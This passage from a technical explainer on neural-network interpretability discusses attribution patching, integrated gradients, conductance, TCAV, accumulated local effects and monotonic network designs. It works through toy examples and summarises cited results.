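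The correction works only if the curve is smooth. In the ReLU example, patching h from 0.5 to 1.5 has no effect on the logit, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 1. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the bend, so the correction changes nothing and the reliability score is 0, which would normally mean the estimate is reliable. Transformers have smoother parts, including softmax and normalisation, so the score is more useful for them.

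Averaging over many prompts does not remove the errors either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign across prompts. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Because the errors recur, exact measurements on a few prompts can correct the estimates on others. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

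Attribution patching also works better on some models than on others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching (r = 0.09). Attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any perturbation type, but their measured effect was negative.

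### Moving a whole layer along a path

Integrated gradients, a method originally designed for inputs, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. Applied to a hidden layer, it gives unit i the attribution

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ⁰) · ∫ (∂z/∂hᵢ) dα, from α = 0 to 1

where hᵢ⁰ is the unit's baseline and α is the fraction of the path covered. The attributions add up to the total change in the logit, a property called completeness.

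Ablation does not satisfy completeness. In the XOR example with h₁ = h₂ = 1, the logit is 0, and removing either unit raises it to 1, so ablation gives each unit −1. These effects sum to −2, but the logit is also 0 when both units are off, so the total should be 0. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each unit's slope is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each unit 0, which is the correct total. Completeness fixes this total for every path, but its division between the units depends on the path. If h₁ rises from 0 to 1 before h₂ does, h₁ gets +1 and h₂ gets −1, which also sum to 0.

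*How Important Is a Neuron?* chooses the path by moving the network's input, for example from a black image to the actual picture, and letting the hidden units follow. The resulting attribution is called conductance. Its original formula adds up, over every input, the part of that input's integrated gradient that flows through the unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that this equals a path integral over the unit's own activation:

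conductance of h = ∫ (∂z/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα, from α = 0 to 1

By the chain rule, the effects of all the changing inputs on h add up to dh/dα, the rate at which h changes as α changes. In practice, one multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation at each step and adds up the results.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall along this path even though every input moves steadily. A unit that is inactive on both the black image and the final picture can therefore have nonzero conductance. Suppose the logit is z = h·g, where g is another unit. As the picture brightens, h first rises from 0 to 1, then g does the same, and finally h falls back to 0. The logit doesn't change while h rises, because g is still 0, but it drops by 1 while h falls, because g is then 1. The conductance of h is therefore −1.

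### Conductance in trained networks

*How Important Is a Neuron?* compares conductance with three other measures, including internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but ignores how much the unit's activation changes. The first test used an ImageNet classifier with 5,484 filters, each treated as a single unit. For 100 images, the researchers took the ten filters that each measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the top label's logit. They repeated the comparison on 100 texts with a smaller network that classifies sentiment. The table gives each measure's correlation with the effect of removal.

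| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A filter's high activation was therefore almost useless for predicting how much the logit would drop without it. The paper attributes the success of gradient × activation to the test, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient over a large step. But gradient × activation matches the drop on removal only if the response curve is fairly straight between zero and the filter's activation. In the ReLU example at h = 1.5, gradient × activation is −1.5, but the drop on removal is +0.5. The correlations therefore suggest that strong humps were uncommon among the filters tested, although a correlation can be high even if the estimated effects are the wrong size.

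Conductance did better when several filters mattered at once. On average, removing 3.7 of an image's high-conductance filters changed its predicted label, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten removed. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. In another test, the researchers used each measure to choose filters for new classifiers that distinguished five labels. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient × activation and 47% for activation.

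The sentiment network also provides rare evidence on whether a filter's effect changes sign with context. Across about 4,000 sentences, most of its 256 filters consistently supported either positive or negative sentiment, and very few had positive conductance on some sentences and negative conductance on others. However, only one layer of ten units separates these filters from the output, so there are few ways for a filter's effect to reverse. Conductance would also miss a reversal that did not change the sign of the total.

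Shrikumar and colleagues tested conductance on an MNIST network. They reset the 10% of units whose activations differed most from those on a black image, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with a reference and needs no integral, had an error of 145.7. Conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds, while the other two methods took about 14. Integrating along the path brought no benefit here, though they warn against expecting the same result elsewhere.

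### Totals that fit both a rise and a fall

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that path totals cannot reliably show whether a response is rising or falling. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

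The proof starts with two models, one whose output rises near the input of interest and one whose output falls. Each model's behaviour farther away can be adjusted until both get the same attribution. The ReLU example shows the same ambiguity within a single network, where the path integral is 0.5 both at h = 0.5, where the logit is rising, and at h = 1.5, where it is falling. The gradient distinguishes these two points, but it only describes the effect of small changes in h.

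The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training produces them. For one family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also used networks trained on eight datasets to test how well attribution methods predict whether raising or lowering an input by up to a tenth of its range gives the higher output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values, which amounts to a sweep. Their experiments concern inputs, but the theorem also applies to a hidden layer if we treat it as the input to the layers above.

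### Counting positive slopes

A concept such as "striped" may correspond to a direction in a layer's activation space instead of a single unit. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for this case in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They train a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on striped pictures from those on random ones, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For every zebra picture, they compute the slope of the "zebra" logit in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. They typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random pictures and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

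*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets a score near 0.5 as "no consistent effect". That can mean no effect at all or strong effects in opposite directions:

| Slopes across the pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|
| 0.001 on half, −0.001 on half | 0.5 |
| 1 on half, −1 on half | 0.5 |
| 0.01 on 90%, −5 on 10% | 0.9 |
| Exactly 0 on all | 0 |

The second row could describe h₁ in the XOR example, or the humped unit with activations spread evenly around its peak. Either would fail the significance test and be treated as unrelated to the label. The concept looks strongly positive in the third row, although the average slope is −0.49, and strongly negative in the last row, although it has no effect.

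Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that collecting more pictures doesn't solve the problem in the first row. More pictures make the concept direction more stable, but the sign of a slope near zero can still flip between runs. They replace the count with a smooth function that scores a slope of zero as 0.5 and approaches 0 for large negative slopes and 1 for large positive ones. This corrects the last row. The second row still scores 0.5, because the scores for slopes of 1 and −1 always add up to 1. A histogram of the slopes would separate the first two rows.

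In the last layer of a network, an average score of 0.5 over many runs has another cause, which is that the concept direction changed between runs. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) notes that if only averaging and a linear output follow a layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so each run's score must be 0 or 1.

### Exact pieces and softened gates

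A gradient gives only the slope at one input. OpenBox, the matrix-product method of Chu and colleagues, also gives the range over which that slope holds. For any input, it computes the exact linear classifier for the input's linear region and the inequalities that bound that region. For the ReLU pair, this yields z = h between 0 and 1, and z = 2 − h above 1. Joining these pieces produces the whole response curve without a sweep.

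Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points and found 266 of about 4.2 million possible combinations of active and inactive units. Two networks with ten hidden units, trained to distinguish pairs of clothing types, used 78 and 23 of their 1,024 possible combinations. For about half of the pictures, the nearest other picture had exactly the same explanation. LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of an input, was much less consistent, and its approximate predictions sometimes fell outside the range from 0 to 1. But these networks are tiny, and in larger ones nearly every input can have its own combination, so the exact classifiers no longer summarise the network's behaviour.

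Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, takes the opposite approach and blurs the boundaries between pieces. He argues that units barely above zero add noise to the gradient. His excitation pullbacks leave the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass they replace each ReLU's slope of 0 or 1 with a sigmoid of its pre-activation p, 1/(1 + e^(−p/0.3)). For the ReLU pair this gives:

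| h | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Excitation pullback | 0.52 | 0.12 | −0.19 | −0.69 |

The gradient jumps from 1 to −1 at the peak, while the pullback passes gradually through zero. A small pullback can therefore indicate that a reversal is close. But the pullback isn't the slope of the actual curve, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a small change.

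In three ImageNet classifiers, the pullbacks produced much clearer pictures of each class's features than ordinary gradients did. Satkiewicz suggests that the pullbacks reflect a set of paths that settles early in training and largely determines the output, but he does not test this directly. Clear pictures are weak evidence for this explanation, because work cited by Kim and colleagues shows that similar visualisations can look much the same for a trained network and a randomised one. The pullbacks were less clear with newer weights for one of the classifiers, and Satkiewicz has not tried them on attention-based models.

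### Drawing the curves

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each example, called an individual conditional expectation curve. They designed the method for inputs, but it works equally well for a hidden unit if the rest of its layer is held fixed. In the XOR example, some curves for h₁ rise and others fall. Their average, called a partial dependence plot, is flat if both cases are equally common, so it hides these opposite effects, and the TCAV score hides them too.

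These curves can include combinations of activations that never occur. Suppose h₁ and h₂ always have nearly the same value. The curve for an example with both near 0 then rises steadily as h₁ goes to 1, but the network never receives h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) proposes accumulated local effects to avoid this problem. *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction* (2025) gives a formula that, for a hidden unit, becomes

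ALE(t) = ∫ E[dz/dh | h = s] ds − constant, from the lowest activation to t

Accumulated local effects (ALE) averages the slopes at each activation s only over examples whose activation is close to s, then adds up these averages. In practice, one divides the activations into intervals and moves each example only between the ends of its own interval. When h₁ and h₂ rise together, the average slope is 1 until both reach 0.5 and −1 after that, so the ALE curve rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0. This curve is the running total of integrated gradients along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If h₂ is independent of h₁ and on half of the time, the slopes cancel and the ALE curve is flat, so plotting the individual curves as well is useful.

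Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, use accumulated local effects to score variable importance. They note that common scores are unreliable for strongly correlated variables because they require predictions far outside the data. Versions that avoid such predictions can greatly underrate these variables. Units in the same layer are often correlated, so removing or sweeping them one at a time raises the same concern.

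### Costs and interactions

Sweeping 10,000 units through 20 activations each on 1,000 prompts takes 200 million runs of the later layers. Accumulated local effects take 20 million runs because they use only the two ends of an interval, and ablation takes 10 million. One backward pass gives the gradients for every unit on a prompt, so gradients take only 1,000 backward passes and conductance with ten steps takes 10,000.

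Path integrals take a lot of compute when each component follows its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for their single correction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reduces the compute with RelP, which changes how the backward pass handles nonlinear parts and needs one backward pass instead of ten. A practical compromise is to use gradients on every unit, then sweep the units that matter most or have high reliability scores, using only activations that occur on real inputs.

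Even a full sweep can miss units that back each other up. Consider this logit:

z = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

When both units are at 1, the logit is 1. Lowering either unit alone to 0, or raising it, doesn't change the logit, so both response curves are flat. Gradients and ablation therefore give 0 for each unit. But lowering both units to 0 reduces the logit to 0. Integrated gradients captures this joint effect and gives each unit 0.5, because the logit rises during the first half of the path from both units at 0 to both at 1.

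Plotting the prediction while varying two units at once would show the backup directly. With 20 activations per unit, a full grid takes 400 runs for each pair and prompt, while accumulated local effects take four. But 10,000 units form about 50 million pairs, so researchers can test only a small selection.

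## Networks constrained or split to be monotonic

Sweeps can find a reversal in one response curve, but they cannot show that no combination of the other units' activations would produce one. Some researchers therefore train networks in which the effect of each unit in a chosen layer on the output cannot change direction. Others rewrite a trained network as the difference between two networks whose outputs never fall as their inputs increase.

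### Positive weights above a chosen layer

In MonoNet, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez leave the network unconstrained up to one hidden layer, which they call the interpretable layer, and use only positive weights above it. Each positive weight is e^W, where W is a number that training can adjust without restriction. If the activation function never decreases, this guarantees that no response curve decreases either.

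With positive weights alone, no unit could count against a label. MonoNet therefore multiplies each interpretable unit by a factor αᵢ before the positive block and each output by a factor βⱼ after it. Either factor can be negative. By the chain rule, the slope of output j with respect to unit i is

dyⱼ/dhᵢ = αᵢ · βⱼ · sᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the slope through the positive block. Since sᵢⱼ is never negative, the sign of the effect is the sign of αᵢ·βⱼ for every input.

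Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez state that each unit can have an arbitrary direction of effect, up or down, on each output. That is true for a network with one output. With several outputs, the units share the same β factors, so any two units must either push every output in the same direction or push every output in opposite directions. The cat and dog network breaks this rule:

| Unit | Effect on "cat" logit | Effect on "dog" logit |
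|---|---|---|
| A | up | up |
| B | down | up |
| C | up | down |

B and C are exact opposites, which the rule allows. But A agrees with B on "dog" and disagrees on "cat", so no choice of factors gives all three rows.

In a longer 2023 version of the work, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a MonoNet with eight interpretable units to distinguish 20 types of immune cell. Its 28 factors determine the signs of all 160 relations between units and outputs. The β factors divide the cell types into two groups, and each unit raises the outputs of one group and lowers those of the other. The unconstrained layers can get around this by representing one feature with two units, one that rises with the feature and one that falls, but this requires a larger layer.

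The 2023 paper uses a matrix of 1/(αᵢβⱼ) to show both the direction and the strength of each relationship. The reciprocal has the right sign, but its magnitude decreases as the relationship gets stronger. If the slope through the positive block stays the same, doubling αᵢ doubles the unit's effect and halves its entry in the matrix.

### A rising logit is a weak guarantee

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez infer from a positive sign that a higher activation makes the cell type more likely to be predicted. That inference is invalid if the outputs pass through a softmax, as in most classifiers, because a label loses probability whenever its logit rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average of all the logits.

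The sign restriction also loses much of its force under a softmax. Only the differences between a unit's output weights matter for probabilities, so anyone can make the weights of an ordinary output layer non-negative by adding a constant. In the cat and dog network, adding 1 to both weights of B and both weights of C gives:

cat logit = 1.5·A + 0·B + 5·C
dog logit = 0.5·A + 1.5·B + 0·C

For the example animal, with A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, the logits are now 3 and 2.5 instead of 2 and 1.5, and "cat" still has a probability of 62%. Raising B still makes "cat" less likely, even though no weight is negative.

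Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, trained digit classifiers in which all the weights from the pixels to the ten outputs were non-negative, so brightening a pixel could never lower any logit. A fully connected network with this constraint classified a median of 98.3% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98.4% without it. For a convolutional network, the figures were 98.5% and 99.2%. In the constrained networks, filling in the hole of a 0 cannot lower the "0" logit, so it can make "0" a less likely prediction only by raising other logits more.

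The signs of the logit changes guarantee a rise in a label's probability only when that label's logit rises and no other logit does. This is easy to arrange with two labels, but with more than two, MonoNet's sign pattern can do it for at most one label, whose logit must move in the opposite direction from all the others.

### Accuracy and interpretation of MonoNets

The 2019 experiments used five tables of mostly yes-or-no data. The MonoNet had a single output and three interpretable units. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared it with a decision tree and with risk-slim, which scores each person or item by adding up a few whole-number points.

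| Test accuracy (%) | risk-slim | Decision tree | MonoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75.3 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| Mammography | 53.6 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Mushrooms | 100.0 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| Breast cancer | 84.1 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| Bank customers | 61.3 | 57.5 | 63.1 |

MonoNet is competitive here, but the comparison leaves out an unconstrained neural network, so it does not show how much the constraint reduces performance. The mammography result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

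The 2023 version compares MonoNet with unconstrained networks on six sets of small medical images. MonoNet scored 0.2 points lower than the standard image network ResNet18 on skin lesions, 7 points lower on bowel tissue and 14 points lower on abdominal organs. The paper describes the results as similar, but the last two gaps seem too large for that. MonoNet had only one convolutional layer, so much of the gap may come from its simple feature extraction rather than the monotonic block.

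To name the interpretable units, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared the 20% of cells that activated each unit most with the 20% that activated it least. High activations of unit 4 went with high levels of the proteins CD19 and CD38, and the unit had a positive sign for immature B cells. They concluded that the network identifies these cells by high CD19 and CD38, which agrees with known biology. The monotonic block supports only the step from unit 4 to the prediction. The layers between the proteins and unit 4 are unconstrained, and CD19 levels had two separate peaks among the cells that activated the unit most. A name based on the most and least activating cells can therefore be wrong for cells that activate the unit moderately.

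A monotonic block would also be uninformative if the layers below it had already separated the cell types. To test this, the researchers clustered the cells by their activations in each layer and measured how well the clusters matched the predicted cell types. The match was worst at the interpretable layer and improved steadily in the layers above it, so a substantial part of the separation happens within the block.

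*MonoCon* (2025) puts a small monotonic network on top of a pretrained encoder and trains the two together to produce compact representations. It also suggests that a monotonic last stage need not reduce accuracy much when the layers below are strong.

### Checking for reversals instead of forbidding negative weights

Positive weights are sufficient for a monotonic response, but not necessary. In the pair of ReLUs, if the second outgoing weight is changed from −2 to −0.5, one path is still negative, but the logit never falls. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) therefore allow weights of any sign and check whether the trained network is monotonic.

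They first train with an added penalty on slopes in the wrong direction:

penalty = average over random inputs of Σ max(0, −slope)²

where the sum runs over the inputs that should have a rising effect. For the original ReLU pair with h spread evenly between 0 and 2, the slope is −1 on half of the range, so the penalty is 0.5. In practice, each training step estimates the average from 1,024 random points.

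A low penalty at random points proves nothing about the points between them, so the second step searches for the smallest slope anywhere in the allowed range. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the slope depends only on which units are on, so the search becomes a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the ReLU pair, the possible cases are:

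| Range of h | Active units | Slope if the second weight is −2 | Slope if it is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | u₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1 | u₁ and u₂ | −1 | 0.5 |

The smallest slope is −1 in the first version, which fails, and 0 in the second, which passes. The second version would have a slope of −0.5 with u₂ on and u₁ off, but the program's constraints rule out that combination because no value of h produces it. If a network fails, Liu and colleagues multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again.

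The check took less than four seconds for 100 hidden units, but the worst-case time grows exponentially, and problems with about 1,000 on-off variables are impractical to solve exactly. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotonic. This requirement excludes some networks that are monotonic as a whole, because two decreasing blocks in a row form an increasing function.

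In the four certified networks examined, 28% to 43% of the paths were negative. Mixed signs are therefore weak evidence that a unit's effect ever reverses. But these networks had been trained to avoid reversals, so the figures do not show how often mixed signs lead to reversals in ordinary networks.

Liu and colleagues also describe a network that would pass a simple sweep and still violate monotonicity. It predicted reoffending from 13 facts about a person, four of which should only raise the predicted risk. For one person, all four response curves rose. But lowering several of the four values together gave a higher risk. A toy score with two inputs shows how this can happen:

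| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | 3 | 1 |
| First input 1 | 1 | 2 |

From the bottom right corner, lowering either input alone reduces the score from 2 to 1, but lowering both raises it to 3. Varying one input at a time from that corner never reaches the top left corner.

In their only experiment on hidden units, Liu and colleagues trained a network to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 2 and 7. Three convolutional layers fed two units, A and B, followed by another hidden layer and a softmax. The constraints required A to raise the probability of the first digit and lower that of the second, and B to do the reverse. With two labels, constraining the probabilities is the same as constraining the difference between the logits, so the softmax doesn't complicate the constraints.

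They then deleted the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for unit A. In the constrained network, this made a 2 resemble a 7 and an 8 resemble a 3. In an unconstrained network with the same layout, the deletions hardly changed what the image appeared to show. The constrained networks were about as accurate as the unconstrained ones on normal images and more accurate under adversarial attack. The pictures cover only three pairs of digits, but they suggest that a unit with a monotonic effect can also be easier to connect to the input.

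### How often ordinary networks break an expected direction

In *Monotonicity Regularization*, Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) measured monotonicity violations in networks trained without any constraint. They counted a data point as a violation if the output had a negative slope with respect to at least one input that should increase it. The measurements concern input features, not hidden units.

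The table compares their rates on test data with the rates expected if every slope had a random sign. It also gives the rates after training with their own version of the penalty.

| Prediction task | Features that should rise | Ordinary network | Random signs | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 4 | 92.8% | 93.8% | 0.00% |
| Loan default | 5 | 100% | 96.9% | 0.00% |
| Comments on a blog post | 8 | 76.3% | 99.6% | 0.02% |

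On the first task, the ordinary network did no better than chance at keeping all four signs right. But the violation rates don't measure how often a relation reverses, because a network with a constant negative slope for one feature would violate the expectation at every point without ever changing direction. This could explain the 100% for loans. The measure also counts a tiny negative slope as much as a large one. The rates do show that a network can predict well without following the expected directions. Removing nearly all the violations changed test accuracy on reoffending only from 68.5% to 68.3%, and raised the errors on the other two tasks by about 3%.

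The penalty works only where training applies it. When Monteiro and colleagues computed it at the training points, violations on test data almost vanished, but 4% to 14% of random points still had them. When they computed it at random points, as Liu and colleagues did, 79% of the blog posts in the test data still had violations. The blog data have 276 features, and random points in that many dimensions lie far from any real post. Computing the penalty at mixtures of real and random points removed the violations from both the test data and the random points. Steering and ablation would raise the same problem for hidden units, because they can push activations to values that training never produced.

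### A group of channels for each label

Monteiro and colleagues also applied the idea to hidden units in image classifiers. They divided the channels of one convolutional layer into equal groups and assigned one group to each label. For each label k, they add up the slopes of its output with respect to every activation in its group, which gives a total Oₖ. For an image with the correct label y, the penalty is

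penalty = −ln [ e^(O_y) / Σₖ e^(Oₖ) ]

leaving out a constant that scales the totals. The penalty is small when the correct label's total is well above the others.

Monteiro and colleagues define a classifier as group monotonic for an image if no unit in the correct label's group has a negative slope. Their penalty does not enforce this. For example, if the "cat" group has two units with slopes 5 and −2, its total is 3. If the "dog" group's total is 1, the penalty on a cat picture is only 0.13, even though one cat unit has a negative slope. The penalty would be the same if the cat total were −1 and the dog total were −3.

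As a test, they ignored the network's output and predicted the label whose group had the largest total activation:

| Network | Accuracy of the output | Accuracy of the largest group total |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.46% | 16.35% |
| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 95.64% | 94.95% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.85% | 0.10% |
| ImageNet, with penalty | 76.50% | 72.52% |

The ordinary networks were expected to score low, because nothing tied their groups to labels and chance is 10% for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for the thousand of ImageNet. The main result is the high scores with the penalty, which show that training can make strong activity in a group good evidence for a label, with almost no loss of accuracy. In Freiesleben's terms, this is coactivation. Monteiro and colleagues also treat it as evidence of monotonicity, but the test doesn't change any activations, so it provides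 little evidence about the shape of the response curves.

The groups also help to detect manipulated images. A normal image should activate one group much more than the rest, so Monteiro and colleagues flagged images whose activity was spread evenly across the groups. They scored the detector by how often it ranks a manipulated image above a normal one; guessing would score 50%. The penalty raised the score from 54% to 100% on MNIST and from 67% to 79% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who also tried to concentrate the activity in one group might be harder to catch.

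### What monotonic networks can compute

A monotonic block cannot compute the exclusive-or of its input units, because that requires a reversal. The layers below must perform the reversal instead. If they supply u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example, the block only has to subtract u₂ from u₁. The constraint therefore moves reversals below the interpretable layer rather than removing them from the network.

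Networks that combine non-negative weights with ReLU units can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. This is because the slope of a ReLU only goes up, from 0 to 1, and adding or stacking ReLUs with non-negative weights preserves this property. Each increase in an activation must therefore raise the output at least as much as the equal increase before it, so these networks cannot make a second wheel add less to "car" than the first. They also cannot represent the certified version of the ReLU pair, whose slope drops from 1 to 0.5.

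Mikulincer and Reichman give the square root as an example. On the range from 0 to 1, any such network is wrong by at least ⅛ somewhere, regardless of its size. The line x + ⅛ is never wrong by more than that. It is too high by ⅛ at both ends and too low by ⅛ at x = ¼, where the root is ½ and the line is at ⅜.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, found that the limit disappears if all the weights are zero or negative instead. The network remains monotonic as long as it has an even number of layers, because the negative signs on each path then cancel. The negative weights also let the response level off at the top:

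1 − ReLU(1 − h)

This expression rises with h until h = 1 and then stays at 1. Applying another ReLU to it gives a ramp that starts flat at 0, rises to 1 and stays there. Steeper ramps approach a step, and enough steps can approximate any monotonic function. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough for any number of inputs.

Such networks are hard to train from a standard start. If the biases are zero and the inputs positive, every unit in the first layer has a negative pre-activation, outputs zero and passes back no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer that accepts weights of either sign:

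output = W⁺·ReLU(x) + W⁻·ReLU(−x) + bias

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. A weight of 2 contributes 2·ReLU(x), and a weight of −2 contributes −2·ReLU(−x). Neither term decreases as x increases, so the weight's sign determines only whether the term is flat below zero or above it. A negative weight in this network therefore does not mean that a higher x counts against the label.

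On five standard datasets, the new layer matched or slightly beat earlier monotonic networks. On the reoffending data, Liu and colleagues had measured 67.3% accuracy for networks with non-negative weights, against 68.8% for their certified networks. Sartor and colleagues obtained 69.3% with non-negative weights and sigmoid units, which are not convex. The earlier shortfall may therefore have come from the activation function.

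Mikulincer and Reichman studied the size of monotonic networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Four layers are enough for these networks too, whereas an earlier construction needed more layers for every additional input. But for some functions that never decrease as their inputs increase, a network with non-negative weights needs a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while an ordinary network needs only a moderate number. An efficient network for a perfectly monotonic task may therefore need hidden units with effects in both directions.

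### Units that all predict the label

In gated linear networks, which Veness, Lattimore and colleagues introduced in *Gated Linear Networks* (2019), every unit outputs its own estimate of the probability that the label holds, so its activation counts as evidence for the label. Each unit adjusts its own weights to improve that estimate, so training needs no backpropagation.

Each unit converts the estimates from the layer below into log-odds, computes their weighted sum, and converts the sum back into a probability. For example, estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 have log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41. With weights of 1 and 0.5, their weighted sum is 1.59, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83. The unit stores several sets of weights, and the network's original input determines which set the unit uses.

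Such a unit is trained to predict the label, so a high activation means what the traditional reading assumes. For a fixed input, the final log-odds are also a linear function of each unit's log-odds, so the relation has no humps. But later layers' weights can be negative and depend on the input, so raising one unit's estimate can raise the final estimate for one input and lower it for another.

### Splitting a trained network into two rising parts

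All these methods require a new network or more training. Zimmermann and Loho instead rewrite a trained ReLU network, without changing its predictions, as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights.

The method rests on one identity. ReLU(a − b) is the larger of a − b and 0. Adding b to both options and subtracting it again gives

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Both max(a, b) and b rise or stay level when a or b rises. To apply this to a whole layer, Zimmermann and Loho represent each activation as a difference, a⁺ − a⁻, and each weight matrix as W⁺ − W⁻, where both parts are non-negative. The pre-activations are then

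z⁺ = W⁺·a⁺ + W⁻·a⁻
z⁻ = W⁻·a⁺ + W⁺·a⁻

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (W⁺ − W⁻)·(a⁺ − a⁻), the original pre-activation. The new activation is max(z⁺, z⁻) − z⁻ by the identity, and the next layer receives max(z⁺, z⁻) and z⁻ as separate inputs. A negative weight swaps the two streams instead of subtracting.

Applied to the ReLU pair with a⁺ = h and a⁻ = 0, the procedure gives ReLU(h) + 2 for the first stream and 2·ReLU(h − 1) + 2 for the second. The constant cancels, which leaves support for the label and opposition to it:

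| h | Support: ReLU(h) | Opposition: 2·ReLU(h − 1) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

At h = 2, ablation and the path integral gave 0, as if the unit had no effect, but the split shows a support of 2 and an opposition of 2. It also explains why the logit starts to fall, because above h = 1 the opposition grows twice as fast as the support. But the logit is the difference between the two parts and still rises and falls as before, so knowing that both parts rise with h does not tell us whether increasing h raises the label's logit.

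The amounts of support and opposition are also not unique. Adding 10·ReLU(h) to both columns leaves the logit unchanged and keeps both parts rising, but it raises each part from 2 to 22 at h = 2. In a conference talk, Zimmermann and Loho list finding the best split as an open question.

Whether raising a unit raises the support depends on the chosen split as well as on the network. For example, an activation of 1 could be split as 2 − 1, and it can increase to 2 as either 3 − 1 or 2 − 0. In the ReLU pair, the first change raises both streams and the second lowers both, although the logit falls from 1 to 0 either way.

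### Explanations based on the split

Zimmermann and Loho use the two streams to highlight the parts of an image that matter for a prediction. Without subtraction nothing cancels, and the numbers reached about 10¹⁸ in the late layers of VGG16, an image classifier. To keep the activations small, they scale or shift both streams together. They also subtract part of the slopes as they work backwards through the network.

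The result was tested on 566 photographs with outlined objects. SplitCAM multiplies each channel's activation by its adjusted slope and adds the products across channels. LayerCAM does much the same with the ordinary network. SplitLRP passes the score back through the two streams in proportion to each contribution. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back.

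The table gives two of the measures, and higher is better for both. The pointing game is the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels step by step and measures how fast the label's logit drops.

| Method on VGG16 | Layer | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM | 26 | 0.938 | 1.590 |
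| SplitCAM | 14 | 0.836 | 2.404 |
| SplitLRP | 26 | 0.871 | 1.473 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0.887 | 2.091 |
| LayerCAM | 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Random scores | – | 0.458 | 1.585 |

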